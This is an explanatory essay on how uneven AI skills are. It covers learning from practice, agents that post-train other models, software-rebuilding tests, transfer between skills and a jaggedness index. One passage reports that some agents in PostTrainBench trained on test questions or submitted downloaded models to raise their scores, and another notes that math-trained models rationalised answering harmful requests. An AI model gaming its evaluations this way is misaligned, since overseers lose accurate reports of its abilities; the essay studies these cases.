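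An AI can learn faster from existing records because it doesn't have to wait for the results. Farmers have kept notes on a great many harvests, and an AI could read all of them in a day. The records have to show what each farmer did and what happened, and they have to include failures. They are less useful if everyone farmed in much the same way, because they wouldn't show what a very different schedule would do.

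An early sign of success can sometimes be used in place of the final result. If leaf colour after two weeks predicted the harvest, 20 rounds would take 40 weeks. Such signs don't always exist. In *Athanor*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied AI agents that train language models and found no quick substitute for fully training and testing a model. The usual early measure is the error that training is meant to reduce, but it isn't comparable between different kinds of training, and models with similar error can differ in what they can do.

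### Learning more from each attempt

An AI that draws better conclusions from each result needs fewer rounds, but it still needs some new observations. If two explanations fit every existing record, only a further trial can distinguish them, and that takes at least t.

AI systems have recently become much better at learning from little experience. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small interactive games whose rules players must discover by playing. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra, one of OpenAI's strongest models, solved the games in fewer actions than the human baseline. The games give immediate feedback, though, and each takes far less time to learn than a profession.

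A longer game gave worse results at first. Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, had models play Earthborne Rangers, an obscure card-based board game that takes a person two to four hours. The models could read the rulebook and keep notes, and knew that only the last fifth of their games would count. The leading models of the time did not improve over up to 30 playthroughs, according to Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (July 2026).

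The players' main problem is fatigue, which removes cards from their deck and ends the day when the deck runs out. Random play loses 3.5 cards a round and expert play about 0.6, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 both lost 2.1. The models also kept choosing similar decks, although the best deck might allow twice the score of the worst. A guide containing an experienced player's advice added only 2 to 3.5 objectives out of 21, though a more detailed guide later helped more. The practice-time formula would not have helped predict these models' progress, because no number of attempts seemed to be enough.

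Within a few months, newer models had begun to learn from practice. Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* compares a model's performance after ten playthroughs of a game with its performance after two. By October, in one version of the test, Claude Opus 5.5 achieved five more objectives after ten playthroughs than after two, and other leading models gained two or three. Epoch also paid people to learn the game under similar conditions. Frontier models now score above the median human on average and occasionally match the best human player.

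Part of the improvement came from discovering one overpowered card. Epoch AI's Benjamin Ou and Avery Yen reported in October that GPT-6 Astra exploited it to get a perfect score on more than half its attempts. The best human player had used the same card. Epoch then banned the card so that the test would measure more than whether a model can find one trick.

These results weaken the case for expecting AI to stay poor at learning from experience. They give less support to the idea that an AI can fix such a problem itself, because the improvement came with the developers' new July models. Practice also had limits for the models that could learn from it. Epoch AI found that extending a run from 10 playthroughs to 18 made little difference.

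### Slow gaps and ceilings

Given more time, an AI can gain a skill it is slow to learn, but it can't exceed a limit on performance. The simplest such limit is optimal play, which anyone who plays noughts and crosses perfectly has already reached.

Chaotic systems set another limit. Small errors in a weather forecaster's measurements grow until the forecast is useless. If these errors double every two days, measurements a thousand times more precise would extend the useful forecast by only about 20 days, because ten doublings multiply an error by roughly a thousand. A superhuman forecaster would predict further ahead than a human one, but every two extra days would require doubling the precision of the measurements again.

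Some problems take too much computing to solve. Trying every possible key made of n binary digits takes up to 2ⁿ steps, so a computer a thousand times faster can only handle keys about ten digits longer in the same time. For many other problems, nobody knows a method that avoids such growth in the hardest cases. Shortcuts often solve the cases that come up in practice, and an AI might find more shortcuts.

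A ceiling on performance limits how far ahead of people an AI can get, but it applies to people as well, so it does not leave the AI lacking a skill they have. Sotala accepts that prediction has limits but points out that people may be far below them.

Second Thoughts raises the possibility that people are already close to the best possible performance in complicated, open-ended work. Computers beat people by a far larger factor at multiplication than at chess, and their analysis of chess openings has mostly favored the ones people already played. Perhaps the number of possibilities grows so fast in complex fields that extra intelligence soon adds little. The pattern might instead only reflect how immature AI was at the time, and the essay concludes that it is too soon to tell.

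### Forecasting and persuasion

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor say they think people are already near the limit of what is possible in forecasting geopolitical events and in persuading others to act against their own interests. They predict that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people at either task, particularly if those people work in teams and have simple tools. They argue that much of the remaining error in forecasting is unavoidable because the events are partly random.

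Sotala describes evidence that most forecasters, at least, could improve. In the Good Judgment Project's tournament, volunteers estimated the chances of events such as a North Korean missile launch. They were scored by the size of their errors, with 0 for perfect foresight and 0.5 for random guessing. In the first year, the best volunteers, whom the project called superforecasters, scored 0.25 and the other participants 0.37. By the end of the second year, the superforecasters had reached 0.07. Their predictions 300 days ahead were more accurate than other people's 100 days ahead.

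Most superforecasters had no special knowledge of the subjects they forecast. They reportedly did about 30 per cent better than intelligence analysts who could read secret reports, though this figure comes from an unnamed participant quoted in a newspaper and no official source has confirmed it. If the figure is right, the analysts were well below the best possible accuracy, but the superforecasters might still be close to it. The accuracy of political forecasts also falls close to chance at three to five years ahead, and it may be that no amount of skill can change that.

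AI forecasters were catching up with the best human forecasters in 2025. In October of that year, the Forecasting Research Institute compared language models with superforecasters on ForecastBench, which asks about events that have not happened yet. Lower scores are better, and answering 50 per cent to everything scores 0.25. The superforecasters scored 0.081 and the best model, GPT-4.5, scored 0.101. The institute projected from the trend that models would match superforecasters in about November 2026. A tie would be consistent with both Narayanan and Kapoor's claim and the opposite view. To refute the claim, an AI would have to clearly beat good teams of forecasters over enough questions to rule out luck.

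The evidence on persuasion is less favourable to them. Schoenegger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders*, had people take a quiz for money while a partner tried to talk them into particular answers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, now an old model, persuaded them more often than human partners did, although the humans earned a bonus for succeeding. It did so even when arguing for wrong answers, which cost the quiz-takers money, so in a small way it persuaded people to act against their own interests.

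The human persuaders were ordinary participants rather than professional negotiators or fraudsters, and the people they tried to persuade stood to lose only a quiz bonus, not their savings. So the result shows that it is possible to be more persuasive than a typical person, but not whether it is possible to be more persuasive than the best human persuaders.

Persuasion may also be fairly quick to practise. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) measured how nearly 77,000 people's opinions changed after they talked to language models. Additional training aimed at persuasion made models up to 51 per cent more persuasive, though the changes that increased persuasiveness also tended to reduce accuracy. An opinion poll taken straight after a conversation gives feedback within minutes, whereas learning to win someone's trust over a year would be much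 slower.

### Agents that train other models

Researchers have begun to measure how well AI agents can build skills into another model. They usually test the agents on post-training, the stage that turns a raw language model, which only continues text, into a useful assistant.

In *PostTrainBench*, Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) gave each agent a small raw model, one advanced chip and ten hours. They also chose the goal and the test, one of seven benchmarks in areas such as mathematics, coding and medical advice. The agent had to find the data, choose a training method and write the programs itself, and it could search the web.

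In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 had to teach a Google model to write short programs. It found a public dataset and began training on about 200,000 examples, but the job timed out with less than four hours left. Claude cut the data to 20,000 examples, trained again, found that a missing file was stopping the model from loading, and fixed the problem. The model's score rose from 0 to 37 per cent in a little over nine hours.

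The best agent in the study, using Claude Opus 4.6, raised the models' average score from 7.5 to 23.2 per cent. The versions post-trained by the models' developers averaged 51.1 per cent. The raw models averaged 18.1 per cent when shown a few worked examples, without any training. The agents did much better on some single skills. One using GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained the Google model to score 89 per cent at calling software functions correctly, compared with 67 per cent for Google's own version. However, Google had trained its version for general use, while the agent could spend all ten hours on this one skill.

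Later agents came closer. In *TrainExplorer* (November 2026), an agent using GPT-5.6 Sol raised the score of Qwen3-4B, one of the four raw models, from 4.5 to 36.5, compared with 44.8 for the official version. The agent's version scored 93.5 at function calling, compared with 84 for the official version, but only 13.6 at creative writing, compared with 49.2.

Zhou and colleagues asked agents to produce a model that was good at everything the researchers tested. Four copies of Claude Opus 5.5, each with eight chips, spent 104 hours training the same raw model. Their combined chip time was more than 300 times what one agent gets in PostTrainBench. The agents ran 500 jobs, about one every 12 minutes, and the whole campaign cost about $12,000.

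The model the agents trained scored 67.3 on six tests that they could use for practice, and the developer's version scored 66.5. On a second set of tests, which the agents did not know existed, their model scored 48.2 and the developer's scored 47.9. These differences are small, so the agents roughly matched the developer.

A human operator, or an agent acting for one, set the goal and the measure of success, and the researchers supplied starter programs and a pool of public data. The agents received no research advice and chose what to train on, which methods to use and in what order. They could not ask a stronger model to generate training examples, although stronger models had produced much of the public data. They mostly combined known methods, with small changes of their own.

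This is strong evidence that AI agents can carry out a long series of training experiments. It is weaker evidence that an AI could give itself a skill it lacks, because the agents trained a model much smaller and less capable than themselves, and it is easier to teach a skill you already have than to teach yourself a new one.

### Getting stuck

The agents also rarely changed strategy. *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (Lim, Huang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1,338 PostTrainBench runs, counting a change of strategy whenever an agent switched to a different training algorithm, data source or sequence of training stages. Only 74 of 3,557 steps from one training run to the next, about 2 per cent, involved such a change. Agents usually settled on a method before they had any results, then spent the rest of their time adjusting the details.

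To find out why, Lim and colleagues gave an agent using Claude Opus 4.6 a journal of its experiments, a library of training advice and a second agent to evaluate its work. The first agent got better at carrying out its chosen method, and closed 75 per cent of the gap to the official model instead of 49 per cent. But it accepted all 22 of the second agent's suggestions about details and none of the 21 about changing strategy. More computing did not help much on the hardest test, where about 14 million extra tokens (the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes) produced one more correct answer.

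When a person told the agent just once, halfway through, to change strategy, its results were up to 17 points better than when it was left to continue. The agent could carry out the new strategy well once told to. An AI teaching itself may therefore gain little from more rounds if it keeps repeating the same kind of attempt.

Some of the four agents in Zhou and colleagues' campaign were more flexible and built on one another's models within hours. But all four settled on the same public data in the first hour and tried few alternatives. They also checked the format and difficulty of their training data more carefully than whether its answers were correct. Running more copies of one model may therefore increase K without adding many new ideas.

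An agent that practises for a test can also raise its score without gaining the skill. In PostTrainBench, some agents trained on the test questions or submitted a finished model they had downloaded. Rank and colleagues used another AI to catch them. Lim and colleagues chose Opus 4.6 for their experiments partly because some newer models contaminated their training data. An AI that cheated in this way on its own practice tests would wrongly conclude that it had gained the skill.

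Researchers are now trying to teach AI agents to train models. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) generates many practice tasks in post-training, so that a model can learn from agents' attempts at them. If this works well, agents may get stuck less often. Other experiments give the agent fewer choices. In *ParetoRSI-Gym* (2026), the agent chooses the data and a few settings over five rounds, and the rest of the training is fixed.

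### Building software

An AI can also make up for a missing skill by writing a program. *MirrorCode*, a test Epoch AI developed with the evaluation group METR, measures how large a program an AI can rebuild without seeing the original code. Its 25 programs include tools for compression, cryptography and biology.

People choose the program for the AI to rebuild and supply the program's documentation and example tests. The AI can run the original any number of times to observe what it does, then must design and write its own version. To pass, the new program must produce exactly the original's output on every test. About a third of the tests are hidden from the AI so that it can't simply store the right answers, according to Epoch AI.

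Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a biology toolkit with about 16,000 lines of code, in 14 hours for $251. Epoch AI estimates that an engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks. At 40 hours a week, the AI was roughly 6 to 50 times faster. The best versions still failed one of 2,001 tests, on a rarely used command. On one of the largest programs, an AI worked for 19 days without human help at a cost of $2,600.

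The best overall score in July was 56 per cent, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* attributes that score to Opus 4.7 and adds that every model failed on the most complex programs. Epoch and METR, quoted in the newsletter Import AI (2026), think the leading models of a year earlier would have scored about 30 per cent. The original programs are public, so models may remember some of the code from training. But Epoch found that models rebuilt several programs they showed no sign of remembering and failed on some they did remember, which suggests that memory does not explain most of the results.

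MirrorCode suits an AI that learns by trial and error, because the AI can test its program against the original within seconds. Many tools have no original to test against, so the AI would first have to decide what counts as correct output.

None of these studies shows an AI noticing that it lacks a skill and then becoming superhuman at it without help. In each study, people chose the skill and the test of success. The AI systems with the most freedom to choose their methods matched existing human work. AlphaZero went far beyond human level, but it started with a method and the exact rules of its games.

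## Does getting better at some tasks make an AI better at others?

An AI that had to practise every skill separately would always have gaps, because there are more tasks than anyone could train it on. There would be far fewer gaps if learning one skill also improved others, which is called transfer. With enough transfer, a system that became superhuman at mathematics, programming and science would also become good at negotiation or farming without being trained on either.

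Some researchers check whether existing models that do well on one test also do well on others. Some instead train a model on one skill and measure how its other skills change. Comparing existing models' scores is easier, but it gives much weaker evidence that getting better at one task makes a model better at others.

### A single factor

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests seem unrelated. He proposed that all the tests depend partly on one general ability, which he called *g*. In its simplest form, the theory is

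score = loading × general ability + task-specific part

Each test has its own loading, which is how strongly the test depends on general ability. The task-specific part covers everything else, such as having studied the subject.

Researchers often use principal component analysis to look for a general factor. Each AI model can be plotted as a point, with its mathematics score on one axis and its programming score on the other. If the best models at mathematics are also the best at programming, the points lie close to a sloping line, and a model's position along the line is enough to estimate both scores. The analysis finds this line, called the first component, for any number of tests, and calculates the share of the variance, or spread, in the scores that lies along it. If the share were 100 per cent, a single number for each model would reproduce all its scores. For five unrelated tests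 and a large sample of models, the share would be about 20 per cent.

In people, the first component typically accounts for 40 to 60 per cent of the variance. The figure for AI is often higher. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) collected scores for 39 language models on 14 benchmarks, or standard tests. The first component accounted for 90 per cent of the variance among the 19 models that had scores on all five main benchmarks, which cover general knowledge, school arithmetic, contest mathematics, short programs and graduate-level science. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) used a closely related method on 156 models and ten benchmarks, and found one factor that accounted for 75 per cent of the variance.

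Epoch AI compared how different tests rank the models. A rank correlation is 1 if two tests put the models in the same order and about 0 if the orders are unrelated. The median correlation was 0.79 for pairs of tests in the same category, such as two programming tests, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. A model's rank in mathematics is therefore a fairly good guide to its rank in programming.

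The largest sample gives the highest correlations. *LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 4,272 models' answers to multiple-choice questions in 56 subjects, from law to abstract algebra. The median correlation between subjects was 0.916. But about 98 per cent of the models were community-made variants, mostly of a few base models, so the sample was much less varied than its size suggests. All the questions also had the same format.

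### Why the figures vary

Comparing models released years apart inflates these correlations. If you tested children aged five to fifteen on spelling and sprinting, the older ones would do better at both, but that wouldn't show that sprinting improves spelling. One of the tests in Epoch AI's data covers models from GPT-2 XL, released in 2019, to Claude Opus 4.5, released in 2025, and Opus 4.5 would beat GPT-2 XL on almost any test.

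Krakauer corrected for the models' age by estimating how fast scores on each test had risen over time, then analysing only how far each model was above or below that trend. The first component's share on the five main tests fell from 90 to 77 per cent, so most of the pattern remains after this correction.

Model size has a similar effect. In the Oxford master's thesis *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) argues that the general factor often stands in for the number of adjustable values in a model's network. When Kearns accounted for size separately, the dominant factor disappeared. This counts against the idea that improving at one task causes improvement at another. It still supports the expectation that AI will become good at nearly everything, because it suggests that developers can improve many skills at once by building larger models.

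Krakauer argues that the general factor has weakened as developers have specialised. On four benchmarks, the first component accounted for 92 per cent of the variance among eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024, 80 per cent among seven models from the following six months, and 64 per cent among four later models. The last figure is very weak evidence because it comes from only four models. A single unusual model could change it a great deal, and the first component would account for at least a third of the variance whatever the scores were, since the scores of four models can differ in at most three independent ways. The earlier decline has slightly better support, because the share on five benchmarks fell from 92 to 77 per cent with seven models in each period. When Krakauer pooled the models from all periods, the first component accounted for more than 90 per cent of the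 variance on the four benchmarks.

Krakauer also subtracted the general factor from the scores. Seven of the ten pairs of tests were then negatively correlated, with an average of −0.24, which Krakauer interprets as a trade-off between skills. But the subtraction alone would produce an average close to this. The five tests had almost equal loadings, so removing the general factor is much like subtracting each model's average score. A model that is then above its own average on one test must be below it on others. With five tests, this makes the average correlation about −1/4, even if there is no trade-off between skills.

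The choice of tests also affects the result. An ability that every model in a sample has, or that none has, creates no differences between them, so the analysis can't detect it. The ADeLe Team, which measures AI systems on 18 separate abilities, gives this as one reason some studies of language models have found a single factor and others two or three.

### Deep and contingent worlds

A general factor could appear even if no skill helped any other. AI developers train each new model on mathematics, code, science and much else, so its scores in these areas rise together. Similarly, a school that hires a good teacher for every subject will get good results in all of them, even if learning French doesn't help students with chemistry.

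Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes two possible worlds that would produce similar scores. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability determines how well a model does at seemingly unrelated tasks, so improving it makes the model better at everything. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and developers work on all of them because customers want them all.

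In the deep world, a generally superhuman AI would have few gaps in its abilities. In the contingent world, it would be good at the tasks its developers had worked on, but could be poor at one they hadn't thought to include.

Epoch AI found a small sign of the contingent world in its own data, though it doesn't consider this very strong evidence. The first component accounted for about half of the variance. A second, which was only borderline significant, separated models that were good at agentic tasks, such as operating a computer, but relatively weak at vision and advanced mathematics from the rest. The five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude from 2024 and 2025, so Epoch AI called it "Claudiness". Anthropic had concentrated on agents that write code, and this didn't make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics.

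Developers also spend heavily on training data for particular industries, which would be less necessary if skills transferred well. But they might do the same in the deep world if training on one industry's tasks helped with many others.

A better test would be a benchmark unlike anything in the models' training. The models that are best in general should also do best on it in the deep world, but might not in the contingent world. Epoch AI points out that such a benchmark is hard to identify because outsiders don't know what the models saw in training. Benchmarks on which leading models do badly may also attract more attention, which would make the models look less general than they are.

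Haznitrama and colleagues came close to running such a test. They gave ten models three tests adapted from ones that psychologists use on people. The models' combined scores correlated at 0.86 with their average on standard benchmarks. But scores on one part, picture puzzles that involve working out which shape completes a grid, correlated at only 0.09 with that average. Ten models are too few to rule out a moderate relationship, but this is the pattern we would expect if reasoning about pictures is partly separate from the abilities that standard benchmarks measure.

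An intermediate possibility comes from an objection to Spearman. In 1916 the psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed that test scores would correlate even without a general ability, if each test drew on many small abilities and any two tests shared some of them. Improving one of these small abilities would help with every task that used it and no others. If AI abilities work this way, training on one skill should help a lot with some tasks and very little with others.

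### Training on mathematics alone

Researchers can test this by training a model on one skill and then testing it on others. Most of these experiments use mathematics, because a program can check the answers.

They also compare two training methods. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate worked solutions, which usually come from a stronger model. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own solutions, and training makes it more likely to repeat whatever led to correct answers.

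In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) used both methods on the same raw model, Qwen3-14B-Base, with the same mathematics problems. The percentages below are some of their results.

| Test | Before training | After reinforcement learning | After imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contest mathematics | 13.0 | 55.7 | 52.0 |
| Programming | 29.7 | 40.6 | 21.9 |
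| Graduate-level science | 42.6 | 57.7 | 55.9 |
| Planning | 10.7 | 65.4 | 68.6 |
| Medical questions | 37.6 | 40.2 | 34.8 |
| Following instructions | 69.2 | 70.0 | 42.3 |
| Questions about a conversation | 10.0 | 28.2 | 1.7 |

Reinforcement learning improved the model on every test in the table, though only slightly on following instructions and answering medical questions. Imitation was nearly as good for contest mathematics, but it made the model worse at programming and much worse at following instructions. Huan and colleagues also examined more than 20 existing models and found that most of those that had become good at mathematics had not improved similarly on other tasks. Improvements carried over better in the models trained with reinforcement learning.

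Later experiments suggest that the problem was the training data, not imitation. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) noticed in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* that such comparisons give the two methods very different amounts of data. In their setup, reinforcement learning used eight attempts at each problem, while imitation used one correct solution. When they gave both methods the same number of attempts, about 138,000 including incorrect ones, imitation improved general reasoning as much as reinforcement learning did.

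The variety of methods in the training solutions seems to be part of the reason. Hou and colleagues had another model label the methods, and it identified 138. Larger sets of solutions included more of the rare methods, and the models trained on those sets used the rare methods more often on problems outside mathematics.

Training for longer also helps. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) first repeated the earlier finding by training a model on about 20,000 worked solutions once. It got better at mathematics but improved little, or became worse, at other things. After eight passes through the same solutions, its programming score had risen from 37.5 to 55.1 per cent and its science score from 44.1 to 63.3 per cent. Scores on several tests outside mathematics fell at first, then rose past their starting point, so a researcher who stopped early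 would have concluded there was no transfer.

Transfer also worked from programming to mathematics. When Ren and colleagues trained the model on programming solutions, its score on a mathematics contest rose from 14.7 to 60.3 per cent, compared with 66.0 for the version trained on mathematics.

In the same experiments, training on poorly written mathematics solutions cut the programming score from 37.5 to 20.4 per cent and slightly lowered the mathematics score. Even training on the good solutions made the model more likely to answer harmful requests. Its reasoning would justify answering, for example on the grounds that the request was educational.

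### New skills or better habits?

A model that gets better at programming after training on mathematics may have learned something that applies to both. It may instead have learned to make better use of programming knowledge from its initial training, which included a great deal of code.

*Where and What to Reward?* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence for the second explanation. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train a small raw model on 5,000 mathematics problems, almost none of which involved programming. Its score on a test of writing short programs rose from 58.5 to 82.9 per cent. When they instead trained the same raw model on 5,000 ordinary chat requests, with another model scoring the responses for quality, its programming score rose to 82.3. Chat training also raised its score on a mathematics test from 71.6 to 79.2, almost the same as the 79.8 it reached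 through mathematics training.

Yin and colleagues also found that 1,000 chat requests were enough for most of the gain in mathematics and programming. A model is unlikely to learn to program from so few chat requests, so both kinds of training probably taught it to work through a problem carefully and finish with a usable answer.

*Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes an even more extreme result, in which ten examples with corrupted content substantially improved a model's reasoning. The model probably learned from the form of the examples, since it can't have learned much from their content.

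Some gains on other tasks may not come from better reasoning. In Hou and colleagues' experiment, reinforcement learning on mathematics raised the average score on twelve other tests from 33.8 to 43.8. Three of the twelve account for about eight of those ten points. On one of these, a multiple-choice test of broad knowledge, the score rose from 9.2 to 45.7 per cent. Most of its questions have ten options, so the model's score before this training was no better than random guessing. The model could probably already answer many of the questions, but not in a form that the scoring program could read. On a test of matching flights to a traveller's conditions, the score barely changed, going from 34.7 to 34.8.

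Format doesn't explain all of the improvement, however. Yin and colleagues examined the model's mathematical mistakes and found that reasoning errors fell from 26.6 per cent of answers to about 20 per cent after training. Even before training, the model rarely reasoned correctly but formatted its answer badly. With 32 attempts at each contest problem, the models also solved more problems after training than before, so they had not merely become more consistent at problems they could already solve occasionally.

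Ren and colleagues found that models can learn useful habits from very simple material. They trained models on solutions to Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The solutions included a lot of checking and backtracking. The 14-billion-parameter model's score rose from 14.7 to 41.7 per cent in contest mathematics and from 44.1 to 53.0 per cent in graduate-level science. An older and weaker model hardly improved at mathematics after the same training, and became much worse at following instructions. Weaker models tended to copy the length of the solutions without the habits that made them work.

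If stronger models benefit more from transfer, experiments on small models may underestimate it in the most capable systems. But habits such as checking its work help a model only if it can recognise a mistake. They would not reveal which facts about a crop, a person or a market the model was missing.

### Why some skills help and others don't

Training changes the values in a model's network in whatever direction reduces its errors. Training on task A also helps with task B if both tasks call for changes in similar directions. For one small step, the effect is approximately

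change in error on B ≈ −(step size) × (gradient of A · gradient of B)

The gradient of a task is the direction in which its error grows fastest, so training moves the model in the opposite direction. The dot stands for a product that is positive when two gradients mostly agree, zero when they are at right angles, and negative when they are opposed. A step of training on A reduces the error on B in the first case, leaves it unchanged in the second, and increases it in the third. The formula covers only a single small step, and the gradients change as the model learns.

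Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Transferability for General Reasoning*, used this idea to choose what to train on next. They first trained small models on one of six subjects at a time and tested them on the others. Training on table reading raised the models' simulation scores by 14.6 percentage points, while training on mathematics raised them by only 5.0. Mathematics was among the least helpful subjects overall. Training on a mixture of all six produced better results in every subject than training on any single one.

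*Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, another 2026 paper, ranks the subjects very differently. Training on mathematics helped the most, improving the result for general reasoning by 25.9 points, while training on database queries made the result for mathematics 4.0 points worse. These figures are changes in guaranteed minimum scores for compressed models, not in ordinary test results, and the set of subjects was different. The two rankings therefore don't directly contradict each other, but nobody can yet say in general which skills will transfer to which.

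The clearest limit is on work that has no single correct answer. Yin and colleagues measured how often models' responses to open-ended requests beat those of a reference model. Mathematics training raised the raw model's win rate from 4.3 to 29.9 per cent, but chat training raised it to 61.2. General-Reasoner, an earlier model trained on 46 times as many questions with checkable answers, reached only 30.3. More training of the same kind did not seem to make up for a reward that didn't suit open-ended work. Mathematics training also left the graduate-level science score unchanged at 43.4 in this experiment, although it had improved science performance in Huan and colleagues' larger model.

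All this looks more like Thomson's picture of many small, shared abilities than either of Epoch AI's two worlds. Mathematics and programming have a lot in common and improve together, but writing a helpful reply shares less with them and needs its own training.

### Learning from games

Games are a harder test of transfer because they are less obviously connected to schoolwork. Practicing chess taught AlphaZero only chess, but it started as an untrained network. A language model that learns a game already has many other skills that the practice could improve.

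Creus Castanyer, Côté and colleagues (2026), in *GlyphBench*, trained a small language model on 100 simple games, then gave it 3,100 reasoning puzzles of 31 kinds. It solved 63.5 per cent of them, up from 56.0 per cent before the training. Other copies of the model, trained the same way on mathematics and on programming, solved 62.3 and 59.0 per cent respectively.

The lead over mathematics is small but unlikely to be chance, since the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 0.4 to 2.0 points. The lead may come more from variety than from games. Each game could generate new levels, while the mathematics and programming sets had only 100 problems each. The puzzles also included some games. The results on contest mathematics and on fixing bugs in real software were inconclusive.

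In *Play to Generalize* (2025), a model that can process images was trained on simple arcade games such as Snake. It improved at Atari games it had never played and at questions that combine pictures with text, and it kept its general ability to understand images. Training on two games helped more than training on either alone.

What a model learns from a game can also be useful only in that game. *Stratagem* (2026) points out that training which rewards only winning can't distinguish reasoning that would be useful elsewhere from tricks that work in one game. It proposes an extra reward for abstract reasoning, which improved results in mathematics and programming. So developers can train for transfer to some extent, if they have some idea of what should carry over.

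### Transfer in people

Studies have found for more than a century that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, yet training people in one skill rarely improves very different ones. In 2017, the psychologists Giovanni Sala and Fernand Gobet reviewed research on chess lessons, music lessons and memory exercises. People got better at what they practised and sometimes at very similar tasks. There was little sign that they got better at school subjects or general reasoning, and the apparent benefits there shrank in studies with better controls, such as a comparison group that spent the time on another engaging activity.

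A strong general factor can therefore exist in people without much transfer between tasks. Someone with a good memory may learn both chess and algebra quickly, and so do well at both, even though learning chess doesn't improve their algebra. If the same were true of AI, a high correlation between benchmarks would be no reason to expect training on one to improve another.

The experiments on language models found more transfer than this, but an adult who takes up chess has already spent years learning to concentrate and check their work, and a raw language model has not. Some of the model's early gains may come from learning these basic habits, as a child does in the first year at school, and transfer might diminish once it has learned them. We can't tell from these experiments, because most started with raw models and none used the strongest systems.

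### From most tasks to every task

A model can have only one to three underlying abilities and still be jagged, although the ADeLe Team argues otherwise. The task-specific part of each score can vary a lot from task to task.

One factor accounted for 75 per cent of the variance in Haznitrama and colleagues' data. If it applied equally to every task, each loading would be the square root of 0.75, or about 0.87. A model three standard deviations above average in general ability would score about 2.6 standard deviations above average on a typical task. The task-specific part of its scores would have a standard deviation of 0.5. If that part followed a bell curve, the model would fall at least one standard deviation below its typical score on about one task in 44. On the worst of 10,000 tasks, it would be only about 0.7 standard deviations above average, and a quarter of the models in the comparison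 would beat it.

This compares models only with one another. The formula for a single factor also gives the general ability a model would need to beat the best person at a task:

general ability > (best human score − task-specific part) / loading

Suppose the best human score is 6 and the task-specific part is zero. With a loading of 0.9, general ability has to exceed 6.7, but with a loading of 0.3 it has to exceed 20. If the loading is zero, no amount of general ability is enough. A system becomes superhuman at every task only when its general ability exceeds the highest of these requirements, which can't be worked out from the average loading, however high that average is. The formula also assumes that the pattern among today's models would hold for far more capable ones.

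The ADeLe Team predicts whether a model will succeed at an unfamiliar task by rating how much the task demands of the 18 abilities and comparing this with the model's strengths. The team tested this method on o1, an OpenAI model from 2024, using kinds of task left out of the analysis. Given one task that o1 got right and one that it got wrong, the method gave the first a higher chance of success about 81 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. So a good deal of what a model needs for a new task is something it also uses on other tasks, but some failures remain hard to predict.

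Transfer is therefore a good reason to expect a generally superhuman AI to do well at most tasks that combine abilities it already has, including many it wasn't trained on. It is a much weaker reason to expect success at a task that depends on something the AI has never had to learn. For example, an AI rewarded only for correct answers to written problems would not have had to learn to judge whether a stranger is bluffing. To master such a task, it would have to learn the missing part directly.

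## How uneven are the strongest AI systems, and will the gaps close?

Tests of today's AI systems show how far apart a strong model's best and worst abilities can be, and how quickly a weakness can disappear once developers work on it. They can't settle whether a generally superhuman AI would have skill gaps, because no such AI exists yet.

### One number for unevenness

The jaggedness index that Morris and colleagues propose begins by putting every task on a human scale:

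z = (model's score − human average) / human standard deviation

A model with a z-score of 2 is two standard deviations above the average of the people it is compared with. Some z-scores would be enormous, such as a computer's at arithmetic, so one option is to cap them at 3 and −3. The index, J, is the standard deviation of the model's z-scores. If they are all equal, J is 0, whether the model is better than people at everything or worse at everything.

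Morris and colleagues compare Gemini 2.5 Pro's mathematics and puzzle scores with those of its successor.

| Model | Contest mathematics | Visual puzzles | Average | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.99 | −1.02 | 0.49 | 1.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.29 | 0.47 | 1.38 | 0.91 |

With two tasks, J is half the difference between the scores. Gemini 3 Pro improved a little at mathematics and a lot at puzzles, so its abilities look more even than its predecessor's.

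Two tasks are weak evidence, and Morris and colleagues use the example only to illustrate the method. Another pair of tests might have shown the opposite. The tests' maximum scores also lower the index. The contest has 15 questions, and the human entrants averaged 6.24 with a standard deviation of 3.5, so full marks would give a z of only 2.5. Gemini 2.5 Pro had little room to improve on the contest but plenty on the puzzles. Even a model with full marks on both tests would have a J of 0.47.

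More tasks would make the index more informative, but it could still miss a skill gap. Suppose a model scores 2 on 99 tasks and −2 on the hundredth. Its J would be about 0.40, less than half of Gemini 3 Pro's, even though the model is worse than almost everyone at one task. To find skill gaps, we need the lowest scores as well as the spread.

The length of the task list matters too. Psychologists' lists of mental abilities have ten to twenty broad categories, while an American database lists 232 work activities and a European one lists about 14,000 skills. A short list is easier to read, but a good average within a broad category can hide a task the model does badly.

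### People and models on four scales

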